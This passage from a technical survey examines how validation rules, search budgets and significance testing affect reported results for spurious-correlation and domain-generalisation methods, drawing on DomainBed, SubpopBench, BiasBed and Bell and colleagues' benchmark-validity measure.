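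- Test-domain validation selects by accuracy on held-out data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle method and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" limited oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose a model, to 20 queries per algorithm. Each query evaluated only the final checkpoint for one hyperparameter setting. Without some limit, a researcher could train on the test domain.

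The choice of policy had its largest effect on Colored MNIST, a two-class digit task in which the link between colour and label varies between domains. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final layer is optimal in every training domain. Group DRO here treats each domain as a group.

| Selection policy on Colored MNIST | Standard training | Group DRO | IRM |
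|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 32.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 58.5% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

IRM is no better than standard training when both are tuned with training-domain validation, but it leads by 11.7 points when both are tuned with the oracle, which validates on the test domain. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain but standard training on the training domains would report a lead of 18.2 points, even if it described both results correctly.

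IRM scored higher because one of its 20 settings did produce a network that worked better in the new domain, but researchers could not have identified it using either of the other policies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete and its designers are responsible for supplying one. They also ask researchers to disclose oracle selection and limit access to the test domain.

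Averaged across all seven datasets, none of the eight alternatives beat standard training by more than one point under any policy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out that the alternatives could do better. Their standard training was also unusually strong, with a larger network than most earlier papers had used, varied image augmentation and careful tuning.

*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that oracle selection favours algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks, because these offer more ways to fit the test data. Giving each algorithm 20 trials doesn't fully correct this, since some can change their behaviour more than others in that many trials.

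DomainBed also measures how much results depend on chance in the hyperparameter search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting parameters and data splits, which brought the total to 45,900 networks. Yang and colleagues repeated only the training with the selected hyperparameters, so their error margins don't account for the possibility that one algorithm happened to draw better hyperparameters than another.

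### Tuning for seven different distributions

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much a method's reported result depends on the make-up of the validation data. For each method, they trained nine networks on CelebA, one for each combination of three learning rates and three weight decay strengths. For each of seven values of α from −1 to 2, they used the weighted validation score Acc(α) to select one of the nine networks and evaluated it on the test set.

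The choice of α greatly changes how much the blond men count in tuning. They make up 0.85% of the training images, which is their weight at α = 1. Their weight drops to 0.02% at α = 2 and rises to 25% at α = 0 and 91% at α = −1.

For Group DRO, RUBi and reweighting by group, test accuracy on blond men varied widely with α, while accuracy on the other three groups varied less. (RUBi trains a second branch to predict the label from the bias labels alone, and gives more weight to the examples this branch gets wrong.) These three methods had the best scores on CelebA among those that use bias labels in training, so their advantage depends on knowing, during tuning, that blond men will matter more in the test than in training. For LfF, accuracy varied widely on both blond men and the other groups.

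Results varied least for IRM and Learning Not to Learn (LNL), which discourages features that reveal the spurious attribute, but neither method improved on standard training. Low sensitivity to tuning is therefore not a merit by itself, since a method that has no effect will also give the same result at every α. A useful method would keep minority accuracy high across values of α, and none of the seven clearly did.

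On Biased MNIST, every method did best with a high learning rate and weak weight decay. Earlier work had recommended the opposite for reweighting and Group DRO. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that when an image contains many biases, some are easier to learn than others, and that each method is most accurate with settings that let it exploit them. If so, hyperparameters that keep a model from learning a shortcut on one dataset may be a poor starting point on another.

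The experiment used only nine networks per method, with one run of each on CelebA. Some of the swings could reflect luck in a single network, especially since the test set has only 180 blond men. But the main point doesn't depend on the exact size of the swings. A researcher who reports only the result at α = 0 shows how the method does when the tuner already knows that the groups will count equally.

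### Selecting by class when the groups are unknown

Yang and colleagues compared rules that need no group labels. They recorded each network's validation scores during training, and each rule picked the checkpoint with the best value of one score. The oracle picked the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle.

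| Score used to pick the checkpoint | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean accuracy over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 (combines precision and recall) | 13.4 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
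| Overall AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Selecting by overall accuracy lost 15.0 points on average, compared with only 1.8 when selecting by worst-class accuracy. This fits earlier work by Idrissi and colleagues (2022), who, according to Yang and colleagues, found a drop of more than 20% when researchers select by average accuracy without group labels. When Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters, the lack of validation group labels reduced performance by less than about two points on average.

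The reason is easiest to see in CelebA. Going by Shrestha and colleagues' results for each group, the standard network correctly classified about 81% of blond people and 97% of the others, while the Group DRO network correctly classified about 91% of each. Overall accuracy was 95% for the standard network and 91% for Group DRO, so someone selecting by overall accuracy would keep the standard network. Someone selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose Group DRO (91% versus 81%), which would raise accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 80.0%, and could make that choice without knowing anyone's gender.

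Blond men are less than a tenth of the blond class, so their errors barely affect its accuracy. The rule still works because the standard network labels too few people as blond, both women and men. A checkpoint that finds more blond women tends to find more blond men too, so accuracy on the larger group is a usable signal of accuracy on the smaller one.

Most of the rule's advantage in the table comes from datasets with class imbalance. Yang and colleagues list this shift for CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments and MIMICNotes, where selecting by worst-class accuracy beat selecting by overall accuracy by 10.5 to 30.5 points. The advantage was 4.2 points on MIMIC-CXR, which they list only under attribute imbalance, and 0.4 points on MetaShift, the one dataset of the six whose only listed shift is a spurious correlation.

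Selecting by worst-class accuracy should fail when a spurious feature is equally useful for both classes. Suppose the four groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data, and the spurious feature matches the label in the two large ones. A network that relies only on that feature is right on 98% of each class, so its worst-class accuracy is 98%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. The rule would still choose it over a network that is right on 97% of every group. In the Waterbirds training set, the background is also equally useful for both classes, since 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. Yang and colleagues' average of 1.8 points is therefore encouraging for imbalanced classes but is little evidence about strong spurious features that are equally useful for both classes.

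The same distinction matters for simple data balancing, which often rivals more complex methods. Without group labels, training on equal numbers of examples from each class raised average worst-group accuracy across Yang and colleagues' 12 datasets from 59.9% to 64.3%. Group DRO, applied to classes, reached 64.5%, JTT 60.1% and LfF 52.9%. But over 90% of the net gain from class balancing came from CheXpert and CelebA, and on Waterbirds it added less than a point. Balancing groups is much more effective against a spurious correlation, but it requires group labels for the training data. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, it slightly outperformed Group DRO on Waterbirds.

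### When the validation set has two minority images

The experiments on CelebA had almost 20,000 validation images. In medicine, a team may have a few hundred, with the same bias as the training data. In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender recreated this situation with five image tasks, each with two classes.

- In Squares, an artificial dataset, the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
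- In CelebA Smiling, the spurious feature is the opacity of a watermark that they added to each photograph.
- CelebA Blond is the familiar hair-colour task, with gender as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, which differ in colour tint.
- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The correct criterion is the layers of cells around the follicle, but its size also predicts the stage.

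They left Follicles as it was, with 1,507 images in all. They made two versions of each of the other datasets. The symmetric version has the 49/1/1/49 split described above. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has the spurious feature but only 2% of the other does. The test sets are large, but each version has only 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group has eight images for training and two for validation.

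Ordinary validation didn't reveal how badly standard training had failed. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network scored 99.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on a test set with equal groups. Delzer and Bender then applied five methods to the same trained networks: DFR, Group DRO, and three from research on explaining what networks respond to.

P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature, and removes it. RR-ClArC keeps the direction but retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters each image slightly until the network's prediction changes, and then a "teacher" judges whether the correct label has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for example, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, which creates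 a new minority example.

The table gives group-balanced test accuracy, with correct group labels for every method that needs them. The last row is the simple mean of the nine rows above it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
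| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
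| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Average | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it didn't improve the average, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause, partly because judging the altered tissue images takes expert knowledge.

Bender also helped develop CFKD, and he and Delzer co-wrote a 2025 paper on it. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but several design choices favour the method. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with groups of equal size. No other method had access to such data. A human expert would have to judge four altered versions of each training and validation image, or about 4,000 images per dataset.

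DFR and Group DRO also worked under unusual conditions. DFR normally refits the final layer on held-out images, but here it used 32 training images. In most cases the network already classified these almost perfectly, which left hardly any errors to learn from. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to one that had already learned the shortcut. They acknowledge both handicaps and say they accepted them so that every method would start from the same network and data.

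The baseline is also weaker than it needed to be. Delzer and Bender selected the uncorrected networks by overall validation accuracy and most of the corrected ones by group-balanced validation accuracy. Some of the improvement over the baseline could therefore come from the selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly warn against comparing oracle results with baselines tuned without the oracle.

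### Where validation scores stopped predicting test scores

When a minority group has two validation images, getting one of them wrong lowers group-balanced validation accuracy by 12.5 points. The uncorrected Camelyon17 network scored 75.0% on this measure because it got both images right in one minority group and both wrong in the other. Its test score was almost 20 points lower.

A large search makes this worse. P-ClArC can apply its correction at 13 places in the network and compute the direction from either of two classes in either of two ways, which gives 52 combinations before any other settings. Suppose 52 independent networks each classify only 20% of a minority group correctly. Each has a 4% chance of getting both validation images right, so the chance that at least one does is 88%. Networks from a real search aren't independent, but trying more settings still makes it more likely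 that the selected network did well by chance.

Delzer and Bender found several cases of this.

- For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, the validation score was highest when the correction came right after the first layer, but the test score was highest at the sixth position.
- For P-ClArC on Follicles, the selected network scored 76.6% on the test set. Computing the direction in the other way, with the same settings otherwise, would have given 81.1%.
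- For RR-ClArC on symmetric CelebA Smiling, automatically generated group labels led to a network that scored 57.0% on the test set, compared with 68.7% with correct labels. Another of the 20 networks with the best validation scores would have done about as well as with correct labels, but its validation score didn't set it apart.
- For RR-ClArC on Follicles with automatic labels, validation and test scores had no meaningful relationship. The selected network scored 68.8%, less than the uncorrected one.

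On symmetric Squares, validation scores were too high but generally rose and fell with test scores. Two images may represent a group fairly well when only two brightness values matter, but they are too few to cover the variety of blond men.

Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO was more consistent because it had only one hyperparameter to tune. Under oracle selection, extra hyperparameters are an advantage, because a larger search finds better networks when the validation data are reliable. When the validation data contain two minority images, a larger search mostly finds networks that scored well by chance. CFKD avoided this problem by mostly keeping its developers' default settings and by using a different score, the share of altered images for which the teacher agreed that the label had changed.

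These results all come from one small network architecture and from datasets with one known spurious feature each. The failure of validation is more likely to generalise than the ranking of methods, because it results from the number of images.

### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by making the following decisions before training anything.

1. State where group labels are available, how many validation images each group has, and whether the validation set resembles the training data or the test data. Group labels and a balanced validation set are separate kinds of help, and Waterbirds provides both.
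2. Give every method the same search budget, including standard training, and count checkpoints as well as hyperparameter settings. If the budget allows, repeat the whole search, as DomainBed does, so that the error margins include the luck of the search.
3. Choose one selection rule and apply it to every method, including the baseline.
4. Choose a second rule that requires different information, and report the results under both. The first might be worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, and the second worst-class accuracy on data drawn like the training set.

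The second rule requires no new training because it only selects again from the networks already trained. If a method beats standard training under both rules, users without group labels have some reason to expect a benefit too. If it wins only under the first, as IRM did on Colored MNIST with the oracle, the evaluator should report that tuning the method requires the information used by that rule. When the validation set has very few minority images, even the first rule is unreliable, so the evaluator should also report the test scores of the runners-up. Delzer and Bender did this for the top 20 RR-ClArC networks, which allowed them to distinguish a poor method from a poor choice of network.

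## Comparing methods and checking that benchmarks agree

Published comparisons have ranked Learning from Failure (LfF) both first and last. Shrestha and colleagues found that it did best on the digit images of Biased MNIST, with 56.6% accuracy compared with 42.0% for standard training. It has the lowest average of all the methods in the main results of SubpopBench, the 12-dataset benchmark by Yang and colleagues, at 52.9% compared with 59.9% for standard training.

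### Why LfF came first and last

LfF gives more weight to training examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network. This helps if the shortcut fails on most of those examples. In Biased MNIST, a digit without its usual colour and texture is probably hard because the shortcut fails. An X-ray or an online comment can also be hard because it is ambiguous or mislabelled, and LfF gives these examples more weight too.

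Two datasets account for 59% of LfF's deficit relative to standard training in SubpopBench. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, LfF scored 13.7% and standard training 41.7%. On CivilComments, the scores were 42.2% and 63.2%. In the results with group labels, LfF's AUC on CheXpert was 0.305, so it usually ranked a positive case below a negative one, which is worse than guessing. LfF failed to learn the task there, which is a different problem from relying on a shortcut. On the other ten datasets, LfF still trailed standard training by an average of 3.5 points, although it did better on Waterbirds (75.0% versus 69.1%).

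The two comparisons differ in several other ways that could matter.

- Shrestha and colleagues planted seven biases of the same strength. Only four of SubpopBench's datasets have a spurious correlation among their listed shifts, and LfF beat standard training on just one of them.
- Yang and colleagues started from pretrained networks on most datasets. Pretraining may make the intended feature easy to learn too, and then the biased network's mistakes are a poorer guide to the minority.
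- Shrestha and colleagues tuned LfF with group labels, while the main SubpopBench results use worst-class accuracy.
- The Biased MNIST score is an average over the test set, while SubpopBench's main score is the accuracy on the worst group.

Tuning and scoring probably don't explain the reversal. When Yang and colleagues made group labels available, LfF's average rose to 55.0% and standard training's to 62.0%, leaving a gap of 7.0 points. LfF also had lower group-balanced accuracy than standard training on at least eight of the 12 datasets.

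The size of the gap is less certain than it looks because the SubpopBench average seems to mix different scores. With group labels available, the summary lists 83.1% for standard training and 84.0% for LfF on MIMICNotes, but their worst-group accuracies in the detailed results are 18.7% and 62.7%. The two sets of figures also differ for CXRMultisite and Living17. Using the detailed worst-group accuracies for all three datasets reduces LfF's deficit from 7.0 to 2.8 points and leaves another method, LDAM, with the lowest average. The main results probably have the same problem, since their figures for these datasets are similar to the summary's.

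To find the cause, someone would have to run LfF and standard training on both collections from the same kind of starting network, tune each method under both rules, and report both scores. Changing one of these factors at a time would show which one reverses the ranking of the two methods. It would also help to count how many majority and minority examples LfF's biased network gets wrong. If most of its mistakes are on majority examples, LfF is giving extra weight to the wrong examples.

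### What a fair comparison keeps constant

Every method should start from the same network. If researchers test a new method on a newer network than the baseline's, readers can't tell whether the method or the network caused the gain. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining set grew from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 14 million and then to 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The best architecture also depended on the dataset, with ResNets doing better on Waterbirds and CheXpert and vision transformers doing better on NICO++.

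Methods also need equal search budgets, though these don't guarantee equal tuning. In SubpopBench, the 16 random settings for standard training on images cover only the learning rate and the batch size. For LfF, 16 settings must also cover a parameter q, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, so they sample the search space more sparsely.

Repeated runs are needed because the same method gives different results each time. On Waterbirds without group labels, Yang and colleagues report 73.1% for Group DRO and 69.1% for standard training, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 4.7 points over three runs. The standard error of the difference is

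√(4.7²/3 + 0.4²/3) = 2.7 points

The lead of 4.0 points is only about 1.5 standard errors, which three runs each could easily produce by chance.

Comparing many methods also raises the chance of a false positive. If 16 alternatives were all exactly as good as standard training, and a researcher tested each independently at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. A fair procedure has to correct for the number of tests.

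The rows of a results table may not be independent evidence either. In the main SubpopBench results, LISA, which blends pairs of training examples chosen by group, has the same scores as Mixup, which blends random pairs. This is apparently because LISA reduces to Mixup without group labels.

### BiasBed's significance tests

*BiasBed* (Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues, 2022) is a test suite for methods that aim to make image classifiers rely less on texture. Every method trains a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs on ImageNet or an altered version of it, with the same default settings. In the final version of the paper, Kalischek and colleagues compared standard training with seven alternatives. They trained ten models with each method and tested them on ten datasets, including silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

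They object to the usual practice of averaging accuracy over datasets, because a point of accuracy on one dataset may not be comparable to a point on another. Their procedure uses ranks instead.

1. On each dataset, rank the methods by mean accuracy over the runs, with 1 for the best.
2. For each method i, average the ranks over all datasets to get R_i.
3. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain.
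4. If they do, use the Nemenyi test to find out which pairs of methods differ.

With n methods and m datasets, the Friedman statistic is

χ² = 12m / (n(n + 1)) · [Σ R_i² − n(n + 1)² / 4]

If eight methods were equally good, their average ranks would all be close to 4.5 and the statistic would be small. Kalischek and colleagues convert it to a slightly less cautious version and get a p-value of 0.000002. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were really equal, so at least some of these methods differ. For each pair, the Nemenyi test then uses

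z = |R_i − R_j| / √(n(n + 1) / (6m))

(The formula printed in the paper appears to have n and m the wrong way round, but this version fits its p-values.)

The table shows mean accuracy on three of the ten datasets. The average ranks are calculated from the published accuracies. The last two columns give p-values for the comparison with standard training, and the final column excludes three datasets made with the same techniques as some method's training images. "Stylised images" means training on ImageNet photographs rendered in randomly chosen painting styles. "Shape–texture labels" trains on images whose shape and texture come from different classes, and labels them with a mixture of both. The two DeepAugment versions train on images distorted by another network. The last three methods modify features inside the classifier.

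| Method | ImageNet | Edge drawings | Cue conflict | Average rank | p, ten datasets | p, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.8% | 22.6% | 22.2% | 5.45 | – | – |
| DeepAugment (CAE) | 73.7% | 34.7% | 29.9% | 2.20 | 0.053 | 0.241 |
| Shape–texture labels | 74.4% | 30.8% | 28.9% | 2.70 | 0.211 | 0.505 |
| DeepAugment (EDSR) | 72.8% | 31.7% | 32.4% | 3.05 | 0.478 | 0.897 |
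| Stylised images | 55.9% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 4.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| InfoDrop | 73.3% | 19.0% | 22.8% | 5.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SagNet | 74.2% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 6.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pAdaIN | 73.2% | 22.3% | 21.5% | 6.50 | 0.9 | 0.897 |

None of the seven alternatives beat standard training at the 5% significance level. Kalischek and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the methods are equal, since ten datasets may be too few to detect a difference. A significant difference required a gap of about 3.32 between two average ranks, and DeepAugment (CAE) was ahead of standard training by 3.25. With the same average ranks on 11 datasets, that gap would have been significant.

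The result also depends on the test's use of ranks, which ignore the size of a difference. Training on stylised images raised accuracy on cue-conflict images from 22.2% to 53.7%, with standard deviations of about a point over ten runs, so the gain is real. The method's p-value is still 0.9 because it came last on four of the ten datasets, including ordinary ImageNet. The test therefore found no consistent advantage across these datasets, but this doesn't mean the method fails to reduce reliance on texture.

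The Nemenyi test corrects for all 28 pairs of methods, but checking whether any method beats standard training takes only seven comparisons. A simple correction for seven comparisons lowers the p-value for DeepAugment (CAE) to about 0.02 on all ten datasets, but it is still about 0.13 on the stricter set of seven datasets. On the stricter set, DeepAugment (CAE) therefore doesn't significantly beat standard training under either correction.

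Running a method ten times doesn't remove every source of variation. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kalischek and colleagues reported 20.1% for SagNet on edge drawings, below the 22.7% for standard training. In the final version, SagNet scored 25.3% and standard training 22.6%. SagNet's increase of more than five points is over twice the standard deviation between runs in either version, so something other than the random seed must have changed. The choice of checkpoint had an even larger effect. Standard training scored 32.6% on edge drawings when the researchers picked the best epoch on the test set, ten points higher than with the checkpoint that did best in validation.

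### The best method on one benchmark can be nearly the worst on another

A significance test over several datasets assumes that the datasets measure roughly the same ability. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked this with the published SubpopBench results. For each pair of datasets, they calculated the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies on one and on the other. If the datasets measured the same ability, methods that did well on one would tend to do well on the other.

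Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. Last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, and the second worst on NICO++, with 23.7%. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in WILDS, another collection of datasets with distribution shifts. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles et al., 2021) compared methods on four synthetic and two real datasets and also found that the best ones varied with the dataset and the shift.

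The contrast between Waterbirds and NICO++ depends heavily on one method, DFR. Across the 19 methods with published results, the correlation between scores on the two datasets is about −0.15. Without DFR, it is about +0.18. It is safer to conclude that a method's score on Waterbirds is a poor predictor of its score on NICO++ than that the two benchmarks reward opposite qualities. The contrast also appears only when methods use group labels. In the main SubpopBench results, which don't use them, DFR is the best method on both datasets.

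Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the worst group on NICO++ may have only a few test images. ReWeightCRT retrains the final layer with extra weight on small groups. It has the lowest worst-group accuracy on NICO++, 23.3%, but one of the highest average accuracies, 85.0%. DFR's problem is broader, since its average accuracy is also low, at 75.6%.

The rankings aren't stable even within one dataset. Bell and colleagues ran the SubpopBench methods again with group labels, and a different method came first on six of the eight shared datasets. LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%, so DFR must have scored at least four points lower than in the published results. Bell and colleagues say they followed the original procedure exactly. If repeating the experiment on one benchmark changes its ranking, that ranking is unlikely to agree reliably with another benchmark's.

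### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Averaging over all benchmarks doesn't solve the problem if some of them measure something else. Bell and colleagues therefore propose three requirements for a benchmark on spurious correlations.

- Standard training should fail on it. A network trained this way should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing for a mitigation method to correct. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
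- It should separate the methods. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- It should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

Convergent validity requires a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues argue that the difficulty a spurious correlation causes depends on how strong the correlation is, how easily the network can learn the spurious feature, and how hard the intended feature is to learn. Mutual information between attribute and label captures only the strength of the correlation. To include all three, they train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with reweighting by group. They then compare how well the two explain the worst test group:

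K = log [P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM)]

X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of that group, M_RW is the reweighted network, and M_ERM is the standard one. If the group contained one photograph, and the reweighted network gave the correct label a probability of 0.8 while the standard network gave it 0.4, K would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A K of zero means reweighting makes no difference, and a negative K means it makes the predictions worse.

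K mostly changes as it should when the data are artificially altered. On Waterbirds, it rose with a stronger link between bird and background or with noise added to the birds, and fell with noise added to the backgrounds. K was also as expected on two new benchmarks built to check it. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and both have a K of 1.32. The other benchmark has pictures of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. The region was practically impossible to recognise from the images, and K was only 0.22. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave values that correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and changing the learning rate or batch size gave correlations above 0.9.

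K also fits the networks' performance better than mutual information does. K is higher for CelebA (2.39) than for Waterbirds, and standard training has lower worst-group performance on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

CheXpert suggests that K measures something broader than "difficulty due to spurious correlation". Its K of 1.35 is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds, although it has almost no spurious correlation (the normalised mutual information between attributes and label is below 0.001). It does have a rare class and some rare groups, and reweighting by group size helps with these too. K therefore seems to measure how much balancing the groups improves performance, whatever made them hard, which is still useful to know.

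### Which benchmarks meet the requirements

To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plot a benchmark's agreement (correlation) with each of the others against their difference in K, then fit a line. A valid benchmark should agree less with others as the difference grows. The score is how much the correlation falls for each unit of difference in K, so a high score is good and a score near zero means the difference doesn't predict agreement.

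| Benchmark | K | Variation across groups, standard training | Variation across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
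| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements, while ImageNetBG, which tests objects on swapped backgrounds, meets none. MultiNLI, with negation words as the spurious feature, meets all but convergent validity. Bell and colleagues say this isn't a criticism of MultiNLI itself, since its creators didn't intend it as a test of spurious correlations.

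The verdict on ImageNetBG is right for the benchmark as SubpopBench uses it, but Xiao and colleagues' results on the same nine classes show that networks do rely on backgrounds. SubpopBench has no background labels for these images, so it uses the classes as groups, and accuracy lost when backgrounds are swapped can't appear as a difference between groups. The missing labels also explain much of the low variation across methods. The classes are equally common, so methods that reweight by class reduce to standard training, and four methods all score 76.8% in the main results.

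The figure of 0.65 for ImageNetBG is also hard to reconcile with the SubpopBench results, where standard training has an average accuracy of 87.7% and a worst-class accuracy of 76.8%. With nine equally common classes, these accuracies imply a standard deviation of at least 3.8 points across classes. Bell and colleagues may have defined the groups differently.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker. Its convergent validity comes from comparing it with all the other benchmarks, and only one of those, CivilComments, also uses text. K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues themselves say that K values from BERT, which they use for text, aren't comparable with those from ResNet-50, which they use for images. The same objection applies to CivilComments' good score.

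Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity partly because each has a near copy in the comparison. The copies have the same K and should rank methods alike, which makes the fitted line steeper for both. None of the requirements has a fixed threshold. MetaShift passes on variation across methods with 2.95 points and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16, but chance variation between runs could explain that difference. The requirements are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a pass mark.

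A benchmark can meet all three and still be a poor choice. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its annotators assigned each person one of two genders by appearance, which could harm people who don't fit those categories.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues also suggest how to choose a method for a new dataset. The user calculates K for the new dataset, finds the valid benchmark with the closest K, and uses the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. Seven were benchmarks, and the eighth was Dollar Street, which has photographs of 42 kinds of household object, grouped by region of the world.

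They compared the rule with two simpler ones. Group DRO had the best average over all benchmarks, but ReSample, which trains on equal numbers of examples from each group, had the best average over the valid benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| New dataset | Closest benchmark and its best method | Closest-benchmark rule | ReSample | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.41% | 85.37% | 87.22% |
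| CheXpert | Citybirds, reweighting | 73.95% | 74.21% | 71.82% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52% | 88.16% | 89.46% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09% | 70.99% | 70.83% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST, LISA | 72.31% | 80.00% | 75.90% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift, ReSample | 35.56% | 35.56% | 33.33% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds, reweighting | 86.68% | 85.57% | 84.79% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++, focal loss | 59.25% | 58.81% | 58.65% |
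| Average | | 71.8% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie in which both rules chose ReSample. On the other four, the closest-benchmark rule beat the better of the two alternatives by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. On MetaShift, it did 7.7 points worse than ReSample. Always using ReSample would have been slightly better on average across the eight datasets.

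The failure on MetaShift shows how sensitive the rule can be. MetaShift's K is 0.18. The closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST at 0.80, but NICO++ was almost as close at −0.47, so a small change in any of these values would have changed the recommendation. The largest win, on Waterbirds, relies on Citybirds, which was built as a copy of Waterbirds. People with a new dataset rarely have a benchmark that matches it so closely.

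Dollar Street is the most realistic test, since it isn't one of the usual benchmarks. The closest-benchmark rule beat Group DRO by 0.6 points there. But K was low, and Bell and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations aren't the main reason networks do worse on photographs from some regions. If so, benchmarks for spurious correlations may be unsuitable for choosing a method for Dollar Street.

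The evidence for dropping invalid benchmarks before averaging is a little better. ReSample beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets (the eight in the table and CivilComments). But ReSample was chosen using an average that seems to include most of these datasets, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

Another objection is practical: calculating K requires training two networks and having group labels for the training and test data. Random errors in those labels also make K less reliable. With a little more work, someone who has the labels could test a few methods on their own validation data and see which works best, without assuming that datasets with a similar K favour the same method. Candidates include the four that Bell and colleagues found to have high and fairly stable worst-group accuracy across benchmarks, which are Group DRO, reweighting, ReSample and CRT (which retrains the final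 layer on balanced data).

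## Testing when the biases or the training data are unknown

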